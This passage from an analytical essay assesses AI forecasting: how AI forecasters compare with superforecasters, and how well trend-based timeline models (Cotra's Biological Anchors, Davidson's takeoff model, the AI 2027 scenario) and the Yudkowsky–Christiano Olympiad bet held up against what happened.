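Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objects mainly that the Institute compared new AI systems with people's forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters who took part worked mostly alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The newest systems also answered entirely different questions from the people, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty.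 The Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems match superforecasters at their best. But the baseline also favored the humans in one respect. A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the Institute had compared single AI models with the median forecast of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast.

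AI developers also get many attempts. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only data questions. A month later, three of them had fallen back as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

The most serious doubt is whether the AI systems make their own forecasts on questions from prediction platforms or just repeat the platform's. ForecastBench shows entrants the platform's current probability, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Cassi's system compares its answer with the platform's and reconsiders if the two differ a lot. This step improved an earlier version's score by almost 0.01, when the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters was 0.017.

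In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much entrants improved on the platform probabilities they had seen. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the platforms, and none did clearly better after correction for multiple testing. Without the platform's probability, the Institute's own models were barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. They did far better when given that probability, but would have done better still by copying it.

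These results count heavily against most AI forecasters, but not against the claim about the best one. Superforecasters also saw the platforms' probabilities, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Cassi's system improved on the platforms by 0.022, and the superforecasters improved on them by 0.017. No other entrant had reasonably strong evidence of improvement. The superforecasters' figure comes from just 57 questions, so the order of the two is weak evidence of which forecasts better.

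Good Judgment also objects that, on many questions, looking up data helps more than judging new situations. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters consistently beat the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. They were right, but one correct forecast can't show that their certainty was justified.

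Metaculus has ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answer the same new questions, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. The professionals won clearly in three of the first four contests. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals' large lead, which Good Judgment's reply mentions, had nearly vanished by the spring of 2026.

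| Contest | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. The scores in the last two contests were close to zero, and the summer difference was far too small to be significant. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

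A line fitted to this table in mid-2025 would have given a very poor forecast. The AI team was falling further behind, and the line through the first four scores reaches about −30 by spring 2026. At almost the same time, ForecastBench's trend line showed AI catching up. A forecaster had some reason to prefer ForecastBench, because the Metaculus scores are noisier and the questions change each season, but choosing between the two still required judgement.

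Some objections, even if correct, would leave the ForecastBench forecast within its original interval. For example, if superforecasters working in teams would score 0.016 better than the 2024 baseline, the trend line would reach them a year later, in November 2027. Silver's forecast of ten years was much harder to reconcile with the data. At the fitted rate, AI systems would improve by 0.16 in that time, twice the superforecasters' entire score, so progress would have had to nearly stop for Silver to be right.

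In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but probably not on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and it is preparing a new test.

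## Long-range models built from trends

Most of the forecasts so far extend one measurement by a few months or years. To put a date on human-level AI, a forecaster has to combine several trends and decide what level they must reach before an AI counts as human-level. Forecasters can't get that level from past data, so they rely on judgement or an analogy, usually with the human brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain, extended the trend in computer speed, and arrived at a date of about 2010. The fastest supercomputers passed his figure of ten trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, earlier than he had forecast, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens *Biology-Inspired AGI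 Timelines* (2021) with Moravec's forecast and argues that later forecasters repeated his mistake.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing in a similar way. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029, which nobody can check yet. His date was 32 years earlier than the median of 2061 in Grace's 2016 survey but only 13 years earlier than the median of 2042 in her December 2024 survey, so it looks much less unusual than it did. Even if Kurzweil is right, extrapolating hardware will have given one correct date and one that was far too early, which is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

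### Cotra's Biological Anchors report

The most influential model of this type became known as Biological Anchors. Cotra (2020) shared it for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* while working at Open Philanthropy. It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, instead of 2–3%, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

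Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several biological quantities as "anchors". One of the lower ones is the computing a human brain does as a person grows up. The highest is the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, at more than 10⁴⁰ operations. That estimate counts only nematode worms because they account for so much of the total.

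The anchors in between assume that a developer trains a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The compute needed for training then depends on how long the network must work before it gets feedback. A task whose result takes a week to appear gives far less feedback per operation than one whose result appears after a second. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for feedback delays, or horizons, from seconds to years. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

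She then forecast three trends: how much the largest AI project would spend on training, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The first two give training compute. Multiplying it by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the waiting time is:

years = log(R/C) / log(g)

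A simple model estimates the years until transformative AI as log(R/C) / log(g), where R is the effective compute required, C is the effective compute of the largest training run today, and g is the yearly growth factor. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵, compute must grow by a factor of 10¹², which would take 21.6 years at a growth factor of 3.6. Cotra's model is more complicated because it uses a range of values for R and limits how long spending can grow faster than the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the model's result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

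Critics mostly attacked the anchors, but under the formula a moderate error in R has a limited effect on the date. If the requirement is ten times too high, the date at that growth rate is only 1.8 years too late. An error in log g, by contrast, changes the whole waiting time in proportion. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates.

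Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* called the approach the best available for estimating such dates, but warned that it had little history compared with fields such as climate modelling.

### The error in the growth rate

Six years later, Alexander compared Cotra's predicted growth rates with the actual ones, using numbers from *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), which had checked a related model by the researcher Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's data. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Crox gives a larger gap, with a factor of about 2.5 in Davidson's model and an actual factor of about 12.

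| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to gain a factor of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Assumed, according to Crox | 15.1 |
| 3.6 times | Assumed, according to Alexander | 10.8 |
| 10.7 times | Measured, according to Alexander | 5.8 |
| 12 times | Measured, according to Crox | 5.6 |

The 3.6 may be a mistake, because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth in training compute before any gain from algorithms. Either way, effective compute grew a millionfold in at most slightly more than half the expected time.

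Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing well, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Their main error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the predicted 3.6 and the actual 10.7. They also left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller error.

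Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and counted the operations this took. The newest model needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which meant that the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

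She then adjusted this trend by judgement, assuming slower progress than the study had found. Her reason was that image classification has a simple benchmark that large groups of researchers can work on directly, while transformative AI might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote in her report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component, and that many readers would want to change the number.

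On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment caused about 30% of the error in this input, and the other 70% was already in the trend. The study's trend of halving every 16 months means an improvement by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this to 30% a year, which means halving about every 32 months. The measured rate was a factor of 3 a year, which means halving in less than eight months. If she had used the study's trend unchanged, the millionfold gain would have taken about 9 years instead of 10.8, still far from 5.8.

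Later research explains why the trend was a poor guide. According to Alexander, measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching a model from 2012 had become an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the large improvements on it, while the most advanced systems could still be improved a great deal. The fitted line accurately described progress on the easy task, but Cotra needed a different quantity, for which hardly any data existed in 2020.

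Two critics had come close to finding the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two uncertain numbers. His main example was Moore's law, which hasn't been the problem so far, but he also noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for this trend and for the price of computing. With ranges, it would have given more probability to early dates.

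The corrected figure is also uncertain. Crox notes that algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than the number of operations. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, beats older designs at today's scale but does worse at smaller scales, so measurements on small models could understate progress. Other improvements help one generation of models but not the next, which would make the measurements overstate progress.

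No one has shown that Cotra's median date was wrong. Alexander says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" for artificial general intelligence, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. But her report was about AI that could multiply economic growth by ten, which could come well after AI that can do most intellectual work. Some readers who use her definition still defend a date around 2045 or 2050.

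### Correcting Davidson's model

Davidson's model, published in 2023, adds a feedback loop to Cotra's. As AI systems improve, they take over part of the research, which speeds up further improvement. Davidson's central estimate was that going from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, weighted by economic value, would take a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and that going from 20% to 100% would take a further 10,000-fold increase. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected the second stage to take about three years.

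Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, and that this "matches the current vibes", but this summary leaves out half of what Crox did.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Both changes, average of three scenarios | 2030 |

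The corrected trends alone give late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also reduced the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox based this reduction on an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If they were already that useful, full automation couldn't be as far off as Davidson had assumed. Crox chose 2.5% from a plausible range of 1–10%, admitted that the figure was hard to base on data, and called the reduction the more debatable of the two changes.

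The 2030 date doesn't validate the model, even though it matches what many people in the field now expect. Nobody has observed full automation, and those people partly base their expectations on the same trends in compute. Crox also knew how fast compute had grown before choosing the new inputs. A fair test would need a forecast made before the data came in, and the one that exists, Davidson's original, got the growth rate badly wrong.

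Even perfect forecasts of available compute would not test the model's estimate of how much compute is needed. A requirement of 10³⁶ operations and one of 2 × 10³² fit the compute data equally well, because those data show only how much compute developers have. The two requirements give dates about three and a half years apart at a growth factor of 12, and more than nine years apart at the slower growth of the original model. Sarma and colleagues observe that such compute-based models shape expectations and investment although nobody has independently validated them. They recommend stress tests as strict as those for climate models, with regular comparisons between predictions and outcomes.

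### Whether new methods break the trends

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's method would be unreliable even with better inputs. He didn't trust the anchors, because a brain and a computer program use computing in very different ways, so knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought people can predict that a technology will eventually arrive, but can rarely predict when until it is about two years away. People foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes long before they existed, but couldn't have named the year.

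Yudkowsky took this as a reason to expect an earlier date than the model's, as well as a reason for uncertainty. If deep learning would reach human level only in the 2050s, many people would look for something better in the meantime, and somebody would probably find it.

Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for the conclusion but not for the mechanism. As of 2026, Alexander sees no new method that broke the old trends. He finds two accelerations, one in the growth of training runs around 2010 and one in the growth of time horizons around 2024. He considers the second too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky meant.

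The disagreement is hard to settle by measuring effective compute, because any new method that gets more out of the same hardware counts as algorithmic progress once measured. It appears as faster growth in effective compute rather than a break in the trend. Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra expected. Alexander calls this a wrong parameter, but it could also be called a milder version of what Yudkowsky had warned about.

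Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued for continuous progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which he and Yudkowsky debated in the autumn of 2021. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. The economy would then speed up noticeably for years beforehand. This "slow takeoff" means *faster* progress before superintelligence, because weaker systems already contribute a lot. Supporters of this view also argue that if sudden, unpredictable leaps were normal, they should show up in other technologies, such as solar panels and semiconductors.

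Christiano's argument is strongest for crowded fields, where many people compete and have already made the easy improvements. In a neglected field, a well-funded newcomer can jump ahead. The evidence on past surprises fits this distinction reasonably well. Protein structure prediction was a small academic field when DeepMind entered it and twice beat the trend by a wide margin. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers language models that many companies compete to improve, has kept close to a straight line since 2024, though it bent upward before that.

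### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a question on which they disagreed and that would resolve soon. Yudkowsky offered events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model or the world economy doubling in four years, but these could take decades to resolve. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2021, each gave a probability that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his own probability at less than 8% and Yudkowsky's at more than 16%.

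An experimental OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad in July 2025, which the contest forecasters had also thought unlikely. A reader of Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed he had lost the bet. Christiano's 8% forecast has a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast has a score of 0.71, so both were poor, but Yudkowsky's was better. Some amateurs did better than either. Around the time Christiano published the terms, a trader moved the play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* from 58% down to 40%, and thought that was still too high. The market's deadline was the end of 2025, which gave AI slightly more time than the bet did.

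The outcome is weak evidence about the two men's views in general. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally could give Yudkowsky at most twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano suggested this rule but then stopped recommending it because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

He had also written in advance that a gold medal would be a significant sign that powerful AI was closer. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would provide very little evidence about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because so few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

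How AI reached gold further weakens the case for a sudden takeoff. Christiano seems to have been thinking of a dedicated effort in a neglected field. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model was a general reasoning system, not one built for mathematics. It worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. By 2025, work on general reasoning models was among the most crowded fields in technology. The model solved five of the six problems but not the last, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. This was consistent with his forecast, which gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

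### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027 in detail, with AI systems taking over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and this leading to superintelligence by the end of the year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says that when they began writing, the timeline was close to the median forecast of lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Lifland also points out that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, because it can be wrong in more places.

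The detail makes the scenario unusually easy to grade. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored each numerical prediction by the pace of progress, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

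| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about compute, which grew mostly as expected. The authors considered compute less informative than other measures, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

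The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

The authors used the grade to revise their dates. The scenario's year of rapid takeoff began about 20 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 20 months become 31, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of from January to December 2027. They also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This unusual form of trend extrapolation takes its curve from a scenario and fits only the speed to data.

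### Objections to the grading

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. It called AI's effect on the speed of AI research the most important part of the forecast, because the takeoff depends on it. The forecasters had graded progress on this "uplift" at 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the figure in the comments, not quite consistently. Kokotajlo said that the 17% was so low because they had overestimated uplift at the start. By their new estimate, uplift at the end of 2025 was about where they had thought it was in early 2025, so it had grown at roughly the expected rate but from a lower start. Lifland gave the same explanation but also described the figure as a pace 17% slower than predicted, which would mean 83% of the predicted pace. On the AI Futures Project's page, the authors add that METR's randomised trial,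 in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, came out after the scenario.

Their explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the objection, because uplift that started lower and rises at the expected rate still reaches any given level later. The estimates are also much less reliable than benchmark scores, since nearly all of them come from people's own impressions of how much AI helps them.

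A reader of the same blog raised a more basic problem. *AI 2027* contains two forecasts, one of fairly steady progress until early 2027 and one of an explosion afterwards. The second depends on whether automated coding leads to automated research and then to superintelligence, and no trend from 2025 measures that. Accuracy on the first forecast is therefore weak evidence for the second.

### The latest update

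In their update for the second quarter of 2026, the forecasters estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which they summarized as 75%. Part of the improvement came from removing some older predictions from the calculation, including their poor predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores and those about compute in late 2025. Revenue did move further ahead of the scenario. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, a step the scenario had placed in mid-2026, and AI still received far less public attention than predicted.

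They also stopped relying only on METR's time horizon to predict when AI would replace a company's human programmers. Nobody knows what horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Their preferred alternative extrapolates uplift, here meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

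months = T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is uplift today, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and T at five months, which gives about 21 months. But the evidence he considered for present uplift ranged from 1.04, roughly a lower bound from METR's research, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

| Uplift today | Months until 20 times, doubling every five months |
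|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 |

The trend line does little to narrow the predicted date until someone has judged which evidence to believe. Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date, though he had picked the inputs for all three himself. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they concede they may have favoured values that fitted what they already believed.

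His colleagues don't fully trust the model's output. When the group's 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman AI programmer, Lifland put his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he couldn't foresee. He now thinks his date looks better than the model's. The new model gave a 70% probability that AI can replace the programmers by January 2030, and another member of the group lowered it to 60%.

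At least one critic has recorded a competing forecast. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. A takeoff by then would clearly refute this forecast. If there is no takeoff by then, the original scenario will be refuted but its authors' revised view will not, because their first grading had already moved the start of the takeoff to mid-2028.
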